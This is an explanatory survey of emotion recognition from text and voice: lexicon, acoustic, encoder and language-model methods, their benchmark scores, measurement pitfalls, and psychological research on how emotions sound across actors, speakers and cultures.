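Training on a dataset's own labels helped a great deal. The team Pai had the best result in all five languages by combining the answers of five large language models, two of which it had trained on the task. In the BRIGHTER study, the best prompted model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 0.489 across ten languages. Training presumably teaches a model, among other things, how these annotators used the scale, including the effects of rounding up, which it couldn't infer from the instructions.

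The Algerian Arabic texts are sentences from a translated novel, with only 901 for training. Muhammad and colleagues think this dataset is difficult because it is new and complex. The high figures for Russian and English don't show how well the systems measure strength, because the competition used the ordinary correlation, which gives a system a lot of credit for identifying which emotions are absent.

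In *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on the same data, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the exact label and averaging F1 over the labels. They tested five language models in 11 languages without training them on the task. Google's Gemma 3 had the best average, 41.9 out of 100. GPT-5-mini averaged 41.3 and scored about 54 in English.

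These scores can't be compared directly with correlations of 0.8 or 0.9, because exact matching treats a prediction of 2 for a true 3 as just as wrong as a prediction of 0. The labels aren't perfectly stable, either. When Muhammad and colleagues split the annotators' answers into random halves, the labels from the two halves matched between 60% and a little over 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. The team used GPT-5-mini, a small model, in December 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do a year later.

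Belay and colleagues also found that all five models scored at least slightly higher when told to estimate arousal and valence and consider the context before answering. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 38.0 to 41.3. They didn't test whether the gains were statistically significant.

Fabozzi and colleagues used the CCC, so their results show whether models predict the actual scores correctly. They trained Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on 706 phrases with scores from 0 to 100 and tested it on 295 other phrases.

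| What the model rated | GPT-4, prompted | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.933 | 0.913 | 0.966 |
| Anger | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.802 |
| Fear | 0.579 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Arousal | 0.535 | 0.493 | 0.735 |
| Surprise | 0.529 | 0.416 | 0.623 |

All the models rated valence very well, even without training. They did much worse on surprise, and the trained model was only slightly better on disgust (0.637). Because the training set was small, the model probably learned more about how two particular annotators used the scale than about emotion. That is useful if a company wants scores like those its own staff would give, but the trained model might not agree any better with a third person. ChatGPT also wrote the phrases, which may be easier to rate than real messages.

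Fabozzi and colleagues also tested RoBERTa models, which got very low scores, including a CCC of 0.008 for valence. They conclude that such models can't represent degrees of emotion. This seems too strong, because a trained RoBERTa reached a correlation of 0.877 on the Russian data in SemEval. The two figures are different measures, and predictions confined to a narrow range could have a good correlation and a poor CCC. But valence is normally the easiest thing to predict, so a score near zero more likely means that the training failed or that 706 phrases were too few.

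A model can have a good CCC and still make many errors at the bottom of the scale. Fabozzi and colleagues checked how well each model recognised phrases that the annotators had scored exactly 0. GPT-4o mini had a respectable CCC of 0.677 for optimism, but its F1 for recognising the absence of optimism was only 15.4 out of 100, compared with 94.6 for GPT-4. It probably gave many of these phrases a small positive score. Such errors barely affect a ranking, but a company that counted every score above zero as optimism would find it in almost all of its messages.

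## How do machines get from words or sound to an emotion, and how accurate are they?

Software can assign an emotion label to a message in many ways, from looking up its words in a list to giving a recording to a large language model. These methods can produce very different results for Maya's reply, "Fine. Do whatever you want", spoken in a flat, clipped voice.

### Counting words from a dictionary

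The simplest design takes text as input and looks up each word in an emotion dictionary, a list of words that people have rated. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, use the NRC VAD Lexicon, which gives each word a score from −1 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance. Their program splits the text into words, ignores any that are not in the dictionary and averages the scores of the rest. With invented scores, Maya's reply might look like this:

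| Word | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| do, whatever, you | Not listed | Not listed |
| want | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **−0.1** |

The output is mildly pleasant and fairly calm, although two of the three strangers saw anger in the same words. "Fine" has one score in the dictionary, whether it means "good" or ends a quarrel. Averaging the word scores also misses negation, so "not happy" scores as pleasant unless the program has special rules for "not", as VADER does.

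The method also fails on many short remarks. Jing and Laban could not score 536 of 2,610 lines from *Friends*, about a fifth, because the dictionary contained none of their words. Most were remarks such as "Okay" and "What?", and annotators had labelled the unscored lines as surprise about twice as often as the others. A researcher who drops unscored lines will therefore undercount surprise. The method is fast, though, and anyone can see which words produced a score.

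### Measuring the sound

A second design measures a recording's acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness. Many researchers use a standard set of 88 features called eGeMAPS, which they calculate with a free program called openSMILE. According to Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues, the set starts from 18 basic measurements of pitch, loudness and the balance of low and high frequencies. Values derived from these bring the total to 56, and six measures of timing bring it to 62. The last 26 add detail about the shape of the sound spectrum and how the sound changes over time.

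Every recording becomes a row of 88 numbers, however long it is. A classifier then learns from labelled recordings how to get from the row to an emotion. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, each emotion has its own weight for each of the 88 numbers. The program multiplies the numbers by the weights and adds up the results, which gives each emotion a score z. It converts the scores to probabilities:

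p(anger) = e^z(anger) / (sum of e^z over all the emotions)

If the scores are 2 for anger, 1 for sadness and 0 for neutral, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct labels get higher probabilities.

This design could pick up Maya's clipped delivery, but it discards her words. Most acoustic features also average or otherwise summarize the sound over a whole word or sentence, which loses much of the melody. Jing and Laban note that features learned by neural networks have largely replaced hand-picked ones in speech research.

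### Fine-tuning an encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns text or sound into long lists of numbers, called vectors. Its developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled material, for example by hiding parts of the input and having the network predict them. Another team can then fine-tune it, which means adding an output layer and training it further on examples labelled with emotions. Demszky and colleagues built their Reddit classifier by fine-tuning the encoder BERT.

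*ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) does the same for speech with an encoder called WavLM, which produces a vector for each short slice of a recording. The next layer combines these vectors into one, and training determines how much each slice counts. The output layer produces a score for each of eight emotions, and the formula above converts the scores to probabilities. Developers who want valence, arousal and dominance instead can give the network three outputs, each a number on a scale.

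In Dutta and colleagues' training data, neutral clips outnumbered fearful ones by almost 26 to 1, so a network could make few mistakes overall even if it almost never predicted fear. A common remedy is to multiply the penalty for each mistake by N / (C × N꜀), where N is the number of clips, C the number of emotions and N꜀ the number of clips with the correct emotion. The penalty for a mistake on a fearful clip is then about 26 times as large as for one on a neutral clip.

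### Prompting a language model

A language model can label emotions without extra training. The user gives it a text, an instruction and a list of permitted labels, and it writes an answer. Models that accept audio also have an encoder that turns sound into vectors, which the language model processes along with the written instruction.

*VoxEmo* uses a standard prompt that tells the model to act as a speech emotion recognition system and choose exactly one label from a list. Longer versions first ask for a transcript, a description of the voice or an explanation. Given Maya's recording, a model might transcribe her five words, describe a flat pitch and abrupt endings, explain that the tone contradicts the permission, and finish with "anger". The software keeps only the final label. The explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

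The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Qwen2-Audio, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 25 and 74 out of 100 on one collection of acted English, depending on the prompt. On CREMA-D, another acted collection, its score fell from 66 to 20 when the prompt asked it to transcribe the speech first. The actors in such collections speak the same sentences in every emotion, so a transcript gives no evidence of the emotion and probably makes the model rely more on the words.

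Models also sometimes give an answer that is not on the list. *VoxEmo* counts these answers as wrong, while Jing and Laban leave them out of their main analysis, which removed about 15% of one model's answers on one collection. Scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that the system labels correctly. F1 combines precision and recall, and is calculated separately for each emotion. For anger, precision is the share of items the system labels "anger" that also have that label in the dataset, and recall is the share of the dataset's anger items that the system labels "anger".

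F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with every emotion counting equally. This equal weighting matters because most speech is neutral. Suppose listeners label 1,000 phone calls as 800 neutral, 100 angry, 60 sad and 40 fearful. A program that labels every call neutral has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for neutral and 0 for everything else, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22. A program that correctly labelled 70 of the angry calls, 40 of the sad ones and 25 of the fearful ones, but mislabelled 150 neutral calls, would be more useful to a call centre, even though its accuracy would be slightly lower, at 78.5%.

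In *Lessons Learnt* (2025), the best way of combining sound and text from podcast speech raised accuracy from the baseline's 47.5% to 60.5%, but macro-F1 rose only from 0.330 to 0.355. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy must have come from the common emotions.

### How well do recent systems score?

*VoxEmo* compares two audio language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which are small by 2026 standards at about 7 billion parameters each. Both were tested on IEMOCAP, the collection of dialogues by actors, with only four emotions to choose from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3's developers, quoted in *VoxEmo*, reported accuracies of 59.2% for Qwen2-Audio and 63.8% for Audio Flamingo 3. *VoxEmo*'s own best runs were almost identical (59.1% and 63.9%). Audio Flamingo 3's training data included IEMOCAP, which may explain its lead. When the *VoxEmo* team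 fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on IEMOCAP, its accuracy rose to 82.1%.

Natural speech is much harder. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that attracted 93 research teams to sort podcast clips into eight emotions. Each emotion was equally common in the test set, so always answering "neutral" would be right for one clip in eight. The organisers' baseline had a macro-F1 of 32.9 out of 100. The winning system, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), scored 43.2 and labelled 43.2% of the clips correctly. Dutta and colleagues came fourth with 41.8 and reached 44.0 after the deadline, when they had finished training one component.

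Both teams combined many models. The winners trained fourteen on soft labels, and most of these processed the recording together with a machine transcript. When the winners retrained four of the models on single labels, F1 fell by about 8% on average, which supports Chou's case for keeping minority votes.

Dutta and colleagues also compared how well models performed with the recording and with the transcript. The table shows F1 scores for some of the emotions on clips the team had set aside.

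| Emotion | Best model given the recording | Fine-tuned model given the transcript | All five models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 62.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Sadness | 51.5 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Anger | 50.6 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| Disgust | 31.5 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| Fear | 16.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Contempt | 13.7 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

The recording was much more useful for recognizing happiness and anger, and the transcript for fear and contempt. But fear, contempt and disgust were also the rarest emotions in the training data. A text model already has some information about frightening situations, while a speech model may need more examples to learn how fear sounds. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the number of training examples as much as how well the voice conveys each emotion.

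These results are from 2025, but newer general-purpose models still have difficulty with the task. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), published in July, found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the most reliable overall of the audio models it tested. The models were still weak at naming the emotion in a single utterance, especially when they had to choose from a long list of overlapping emotions. They did better with a reference recording for comparison, much as GPT-3.5 judged the emotional intensity of tweets better by comparing them.

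*EmoS* (August 2026) compares people and models on two perception tests. People scored 83.0% and 83.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio scored 43.5% and 60.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.5% and 54.0%. Both models were old by then, so the comparison probably understates what the strongest models can do. The team also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which raised its scores from 32.0% and 40.0% to 89.5% and 71.0%. It beat people on the first test, though some of the gain may come from learning the style of the questions.

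### The ceiling that disagreement sets

All of these scores measure agreement with labels, which come from different sources. In *VoxEmo*'s seven collections of natural speech and television dialogue, listeners supplied the labels. In most of its 28 acted collections, the label is the emotion the actor was asked to express. An accuracy of 80% can therefore mean agreement with listeners or with actors' instructions, but neither measures agreement with what speakers say they felt.

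When listeners supply the labels, their disagreement limits how accurate a program can be. Suppose 60% of listeners would hear anger in a clip and 40% would hear sadness. The majority of a five-person panel would then choose anger 68% of the time. The best possible program would always answer "anger" for such clips and would be right 68% of the time. A single listener would match the panel only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32).

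A program can therefore match a panel better than an individual does just by giving the most common answer every time, without detecting anything that people miss. This probably explains part of the advantage Hume AI reported for its model over an individual rater.

Schuhmann and colleagues have a similar result for their 40 emotions. Their best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 against the experts' majority answers, while the experts' consistency with one another was about 0.57. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of correct answers on clips with the emotion and on clips without it, so guessing scores 0.5. But the team chose the model's cutoff for each emotion using the same labels it then tested the model on. Another model, whose scores had no relation to the experts' votes (a correlation of −0.01), still reached 0.58 with this method. The gap between 0.70 and 0.57 therefore overstates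 the software's advantage, and Schuhmann and colleagues say that it is not evidence of superhuman perception.

Researchers can also raise the maximum achievable accuracy by removing difficult clips. *VoxEmo*, for instance, leaves out podcast clips on which the listeners reached no agreement, but a call centre can't exclude callers whose emotions are hard to identify.

### Do audio models listen, or only read?

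Most audio language models are text models to which developers later added sound. Such a model may do well on emotional speech by relying on the words, since someone who says "I'm furious" usually sounds angry too. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* by varying whether the words and the voice conveyed the same emotion.

When actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 34.9% of the emotions from the recording alone and 41.7% when it also had the transcript. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 16.9%, so the model did use the sound. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, no model scored above 22.7%, less than the 32.6% from always choosing the most common emotion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely largely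 on the words rather than the sound. That was a fair summary of these models in October 2025, but several newer generations have appeared since.

Jing and Laban's study, from October 2026, looks at conflicts that occur in existing recordings instead of constructing them. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the valence, arousal and dominance of the words with the dictionary method described above.
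2. Estimate the same three values from the sound with a fine-tuned speech encoder.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, and convert it to a probability that the words and tone conflict.
4. Test whether a higher probability goes with more errors by an audio language model, after allowing for the emotion, the length of the recording and other differences.

Two people checked the conflict scores by judging 180 acted utterances, using both the recording and the transcript. They agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.46), but the scores correlated fairly well with their judgments (0.65). The raters saw a conflict in 15–17% of utterances with low scores and in 85–92% of those with middle or high scores. The method can separate conflict from agreement, but it may not separate mild conflicts from strong ones. Smaller checks on the other two collections gave similar results.

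OpenAI's GPT-audio was the most accurate of the three models tested. When the prompt explained how to handle conflicts, it correctly labelled 94.4% of matching acted utterances and 85.1% of conflicting ones. The table shows how its errors changed with the conflict score across all prompts. An odds ratio above 1 means errors became more likely as the score rose by one standard deviation.

| Recordings | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
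|---|---|---|
| Acted sentences (eNTERFACE) | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| *Friends* (MELD) | 1.11, possibly chance | 1.15 |
| Unscripted online videos (CMU-MOSEI) | 1.22 | 1.20 |

These effects are small. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise an error rate of 40% to about 44%. Jing and Laban interpret the right-hand column as showing that the model makes more errors when it has to combine words and tone that disagree. The results for acted sentences support this interpretation, because conflict increased errors there only when the model received the audio. But in the online videos, the conflict score predicted errors equally well when the model had only the transcript and could not have detected a conflict. For those videos, the score may partly reflect unusual or ambiguous wording.

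The effect on *Friends* disappeared when the team used a different audio encoder, and the effect on the videos disappeared when the team counted unusable answers as errors. The other two models showed no clear effect on either collection.

GPT-audio evidently used the sound as well as the words, because adding audio changed its accuracy in both collections. With the longer prompt, audio raised its accuracy on acted sentences from 81.4% to 90.7%. On *Friends*, audio lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%, even though, by the study's measurements, the voice pointed to the correct emotion in 24% of the conflicting lines while the transcript was misleading. "Oh, that's so Monica", for example, can be affectionate or sarcastic, and only the delivery tells a listener which. GPT-audio therefore used the sound badly on the kind of speech where tone matters most.

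This weakness may be shrinking. *MuLA-Bench* (September 2026) asks general questions about long recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly when the evidence was in the meaning of the words, but only 27% when it was in the sound. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79% and 55%. The questions were not specifically about emotion, so someone still needs to repeat the emotion tests with the newer models.

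### New collections and new languages

A company's calls rarely resemble a research dataset, so it matters how well a system trained on one collection works on another. *VoxEmo* fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on each of four English collections and tested each version on all four. Each column below gives macro-F1 scores on one test set, so the fair comparison is within a column.

| Trained on | CREMA-D (acted) | IEMOCAP (acted) | MELD (*Friends*) | MSP-Podcast |
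|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | **91.1** | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | **82.4** | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | **39.3** | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | **29.2** |

Training on a different collection from the one used for testing usually lowered the score by 1 to 15 points. The model trained on IEMOCAP, whose fine-tuning data had no examples of disgust, fear or surprise, scored lowest on *Friends*. Podcasts were the exception, because the model trained on *Friends* did best on them and the other three scored below 32. Perhaps the common emotions dominate the podcast data so much that the model trained on them learned little about the others.

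Fine-tuning on the wrong data can also lower a model's score. After fine-tuning on podcasts, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 36.6 on CREMA-D, 23 points lower than without fine-tuning.

Results vary even more between languages. The next table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 with its best prompt and after fine-tuning on the same collection.

| Language | Emotions | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
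| German | 7 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| English (CREMA-D) | 6 | 66.2 | 91.1 |
| Persian | 6 | 59.4 | 88.3 |
| Bangla | 7 | 32.4 | 76.2 |
| Thai | 5 | 25.5 | 72.3 |
| Italian | 7 | 22.3 | 74.6 |

Training on the same recordings raised the low scores for Italian, Thai and Bangla above 70, so the emotions were audible in them. In Italian, the fine-tuned model matched the actor's intended emotion for 74.6% of test clips. This falls between the accuracy of individual listeners and that of their majority vote, both measured on the whole collection.

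But those high scores come from acted speech. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio averaged 66.0 on the acted collections but only 40.1 on natural speech and television dialogue. An Italian company should not expect a model that was 75% accurate on Italian actors to be as accurate on its phone calls. It would get a better estimate by having several people label a few hundred of its calls and testing the model on those.

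## Does each emotion have its own sound in the voice?

Software can recognise an emotion from the voice only if the emotion changes how the voice sounds. Strong emotions are likely to do this because they affect breathing and muscle tension, which affect how the vocal folds vibrate and how a speaker forms words. If fear and anger prepare the body for different actions, as basic emotion theorists believe, each may also change the voice in its own way. Researchers who describe emotions mainly by arousal and valence would predict that an agitated voice sounds different from a calm one, but not necessarily that an angry voice sounds different from a frightened one.

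### Vocal profiles

The best-known attempt to describe how each emotion sounds is Banse and Scherer's *Acoustic profiles in vocal emotion expression* (1996). They recorded actors portraying 14 emotions while speaking meaningless sentences such as "hät san dig prong nju ven tsi", so that the words gave no clue to the emotion. They measured 29 acoustic features of the recordings and asked listeners to name the emotions. The 16 most useful features included four measures of pitch, one of speed and one of loudness. The rest described timbre, the quality that makes a voice sound bright, dull or thin.

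Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues summarise the profiles of ten of the emotions.

| Emotion | How the voice sounds |
|---|---|
| Hot anger | High and bright, with limited changes in pitch |
| Panic fear | High, with limited changes in pitch |
| Desperation | High, bright and slow, with limited changes in pitch |
| Elation | High, with some changes in pitch |
| Anxiety | Quiet, in the middle pitch range, with limited changes in pitch |
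| Sadness | Quiet and thin |
| Shame | Quiet |
| Boredom | Low, quiet and slow |
| Pride | Low |
| Contempt | Low, with some changes in pitch |

A statistical classifier that used the acoustic features identified the emotions remarkably well, and it tended to confuse the same ones as the listeners did. This is the best evidence in the study that emotions differ in more than arousal. But a quiet voice is the whole profile for shame and part of the profiles for anxiety, sadness and boredom, so quietness alone can't identify any of them. For the other four emotions (happiness, cold anger, interest and disgust), the features predicted listeners' answers less well, or it was unclear which features mattered. Cold anger is probably the closest match to Maya's flat, clipped "Fine."

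The table describes the features that predicted which emotion listeners would choose when they heard acted speech. People who really feel ashamed, for example, may sound different.

### From the speaker to the listener

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to explain how people see, and researchers later applied it to the voice. In the model's first link, the speaker's state shapes cues such as loudness and pitch. In the second, a listener combines these cues into a judgment. No single cue is reliable, so the listener has to weigh several.

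Either link, from emotion to vocal cues or from cues to the listener's judgment, can fail. A furious man who keeps his voice down because a child is asleep produces few of the usual cues, so even a skilled listener may miss his anger. A woman who shouts because the phone line is bad may sound angry when she isn't. Listeners may also overlook cues that would have helped them. *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* notes that, in the model, the cues speakers use do not all have to affect listeners' judgments.

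Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, explain how researchers measure the two links. They use the cues to predict the speaker's emotion, use the same cues to predict the listeners' judgments, and compare the two sets of predictions. The usual equation is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ** is the listeners' accuracy, measured as the correlation between the emotion and their judgments.
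- **Rₑ** is how well the cues predict the emotion.
- **Rₛ** is how well the cues predict the judgments.
- **G** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if listeners give each cue about the right weight.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two predictions miss. It is above zero if listeners use a helpful cue that the researchers did not measure.

Suppose anger changes the voice consistently (Rₑ = 0.8), listeners respond consistently to the same cues (Rₛ = 0.8), and C is zero. If listeners weigh the cues almost correctly (G = 0.9), their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. If they mostly rely on the wrong cues (G = 0.3), it falls to 0.19, although anger sounds as distinctive as before. An emotion can therefore have its own sound even if listeners recognize it poorly. Listeners can also agree on an emotion that has no sound of its own, because they may all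 be using the same misleading cue.

Software trained on listeners' labels learns how the sound of a voice relates to the emotion listeners hear in it. Software trained on acted speech, with the intended emotion as the label, learns how the sound relates to the emotion an actor was told to express, which the actor did not necessarily feel.

Bänziger and colleagues applied the model to 304 recordings by German- and French-speaking actors. They also had people rate how the voices sounded, for example how rough or unsteady, as a step between the measured sound and the judgment of emotion. Arousal was central to how listeners inferred emotions, but anger, fear, happiness and sadness also had combinations of cues that did not depend on arousal. Ratings of roughness and unsteadiness predicted much of what listeners inferred, but the acoustic measurements explained these ratings poorly. Some emotions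 may therefore have a sound that people can hear but researchers can't yet measure well.

### Why the descriptions do not agree

Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues looked through publications from 1996 to 2021 that cited Banse and Scherer, expecting to describe how each emotion sounds. They found no consensus, which they call "unexpected and probably disappointing". Researchers had measured more and more features, but their findings about particular emotions did not match.

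The largest analysis in the review covered 3,000 minutes of emotional speech from around the world. Seven factors accounted for 57% of the variance in the acoustic measurements: voice quality, loudness, pitch and resonance, rhythm, small irregularities in loudness, variation in pitch, and a standard summary of the sound spectrum. This percentage doesn't measure how much of a speaker's emotion the voice reveals. The seven factors were much the same in the most common countries and languages, but the link between sound and emotion varied from one collection of speech to another.

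Research on speech has most consistently found that acoustic cues track arousal, according to *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions*, which reviews this research because theories of emotion in music often rely on it. Patterns for valence or for particular emotions have been harder to find. One explanation is that a single emotion word covers very different states. For example, "anger" includes both explosive anger, which is loud, and repressed anger, which isn't, so averaging their acoustic measurements gives a profile that fits neither.

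Sad voices are often described as low in pitch, but whether they are low depends on what they are compared with. *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification* (2025) measured how far the pitch of emotional sentences was from that of the same speaker's neutral sentences, in standard deviations of the speaker's neutral pitch.

| Emotion | Average pitch above neutral | Spread (standard deviation) |
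|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Anger | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Sadness | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Surprise | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Sad sentences were lower than happy ones but, on average, well above neutral. The spread was larger than the average rise above neutral, so some sad sentences were probably below neutral. A program that used a lowered voice as its sign of sadness would get many of these sentences wrong.

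Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflicting results. Some researchers study single vowels and others whole sentences. Many discard recordings whose emotion a first group of listeners did not recognise, so the remaining clips are more alike, and perhaps more stereotyped, than ordinary speech. Broad categories also contribute, because "positive emotion" includes joy and amusement, which tend to raise the pitch, as well as lust and admiration, which tend to lower it.

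Machine learning gives more support to the idea that each emotion has its own sound, at least for acted speech. In the *VoxEmo* tests, training Qwen2-Audio on one collection of recordings of English-speaking actors improved its score on another, in which the words gave no clue to the emotion. Some of what the model learned from one group of actors must have applied to the other, even if nobody can describe it as a simple profile.

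### Acted and spontaneous speech

Most of this evidence comes from actors, who may exaggerate or follow conventions that other people don't. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, tested this with 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 collections in five languages. The original researchers had classified each clip as posed or spontaneous.

Posed and spontaneous speech differed less in sound than critics of using acted speech might expect. The team compared 13 acoustic features in 428 clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness. If acting distorts how emotions sound, the acoustic differences between emotions should change when speech is posed. They did for five features in low-intensity clips and three in medium-intensity clips. For example, mild posed happiness had a wider pitch range than mild spontaneous happiness. The team had too few high-intensity clips to make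 the same comparison.

Juslin and colleagues thought the strength of the emotion might explain why earlier researchers had found clear patterns in acted speech but not in spontaneous speech. Actors usually portray strong emotions, whereas people in recorded discussions usually show weak ones. In Plutchik's cone model of emotions, weak emotions are close together at the point and strong ones are far apart. To test their idea, the team had 17 listeners label each of 60 spontaneous clips, 20 at each of three levels of intensity, as one of eight kinds of emotion or "other emotion".

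| | Low intensity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who chose the most common answer | 46% | 58% | 72% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Clues in the words (0 to 4) | 0.65 | 1.29 | 1.52 |

Agreement rose with intensity, as the cone predicts, but part of the rise may have come from the words. Earlier ratings of how much the words revealed about the emotion, shown in the last row, also rose with intensity, and the listeners understood the Swedish and English clips well enough to use such clues. The percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because for many clips nobody knew which emotion the speaker had felt or meant to express.

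The result is less encouraging for everyday recordings than for dramatic ones. Spontaneous clips in the full collection averaged only 1.28 on an intensity scale from 0 to 4, even though the team had looked for emotional passages. An ordinary phone call is probably closer to the left-hand column than to the right.

Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, matched real and acted speech more closely. They took 80 short clips from German radio interviews with people such as lottery winners and parents whose child had died. They removed passages whose words gave away the emotion, leaving phrases like "I have known him for 43 years". Actors who knew the situation and the emotion, but had not heard the original, then performed the same passages.

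The 120 listeners, in Germany, Romania and Indonesia, correctly distinguished real from acted speech 58.73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right about 68% of the real clips but only 50% of the acted ones, largely because they tended to answer "real". They chose the right emotion from four options 40.65% of the time. Acting made little difference overall (43% correct for acted clips and 39% for real ones), but listeners recognised anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was real. Fear was hard to recognise in both.

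These scores are low compared with most studies of acted speech. Jürgens and colleagues had not selected clips for being easy to recognise, and the clips lasted only about two seconds. They could not ask the speakers what they felt, so they inferred the "correct" answers for the real clips from the situation and what the person said. If a grieving parent felt angry at that moment, a listener who chose anger would have been marked wrong despite being right.

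Juslin and colleagues' listeners were better at noticing acting. They rated how genuine 117 clips sounded on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave spontaneous clips an average of 3.45 and posed ones 2.66. The difference may lie in the acting, since actors can apparently come close to real speech when they have real material to perform. Jürgens and colleagues gave their actors several sentences from a real situation, while many posed collections use neutral sentences without any context.

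### What the actor intended and what listeners heard

With acted speech, researchers can compare the emotion the speaker was asked to act with the one listeners hear. Giordano and colleagues did this for the Italian clips in Emozionalmente, and the next table shows how often the listeners' most common answer matched the intended emotion.

| Votes for the most common answer | Clips | Matched the intended emotion |
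|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66% |
| 2 of 5, without a tie | 416 | 48% |
| Tie | 715 | 60% |

The five listeners always identified the emotion the speaker had been told to express when they were unanimous. If they disagreed, the "correct" answer could depend on whether a clip was labelled with the instructed emotion or the listeners' most common answer. This mattered most for fear, where the two labels matched for only 67% of clips, compared with 92% for neutral speech.

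The choice also changed how accurate software appeared to be. The best model trained and tested on intended emotions was right for 82.5% of clips, averaged over the seven emotions. The best one trained and tested on the listeners' most common answers scored 74.6%. When Giordano and colleagues tested both kinds of model against the listeners' answers, the models scored almost the same on average (73.9% for those trained on intended emotions and 73.1% for the others), so training on listeners' answers doesn't explain the lower score. Listeners' answers are harder to predict because many are close votes that one more listener could have reversed.

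The software's 82.5% is also slightly higher than the 79.1% of clips for which the listeners' most common answer matched the instruction. In the lens model's terms, the speakers may have produced cues that the software used and the listeners didn't. But the software had trained on thousands of clips from the same collection, and the team picked the best of 63 versions by their test scores, which inflates the result.

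### Listening to another language

If an emotion has the same sound everywhere, people should recognise it in a language they don't know. They do, but less well than in their own. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, played meaningless sentences in English, Mandarin and Hindi to 24 Canadian and 23 Chinese listeners. In the scores below, a listener's score for anger, for example, is the share of angry clips they called angry multiplied by the share of their "angry" answers that were right. A listener who answers "angry" every time therefore can't score well on anger.

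| Listeners | English | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Each group did best in its own language. The Chinese listeners' fairly good score for English is weak evidence of universal sounds, because most of them spoke some English. Both groups scored low on Hindi, which was new to them, but the Hindi recordings may also have been less clear. In an earlier test, native Hindi speakers recognised the emotions in them only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for native English speakers and 85% for native Mandarin speakers hearing recordings in their own languages.

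In a 2021 meta-analysis of cross-cultural studies of the voice, Petri Laukka and Hillary Elfenbein also found that listeners recognised many emotions across cultures better than chance, and did better with speakers from their own culture. This advantage tended to be larger when the cultures were further apart. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of either theory, because foreign listeners would do no better than chance if the conventions were purely local, and nobody would have an advantage if each emotion had a fixed universal sound.

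Culture can also affect which answer people favour when they are unsure. In the study by Jürgens and colleagues, German listeners leaned towards "anger" when judging the real radio clips, while Romanian and Indonesian listeners leaned towards "sadness". A company that had the same calls labelled in two countries could therefore get different proportions labelled as angry, and software trained on each set of labels would reproduce the difference.

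Zhang and Pell also asked listeners how strongly the speakers felt the emotion, as well as how strongly they expressed it. Both groups thought the feeling was at least as strong as the expression, especially for unpleasant, highly activated emotions. The speakers were performing on request and may have felt very little, so listeners can apparently infer strong feelings from a voice that provides no evidence of them.

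### Cries, laughs and screams

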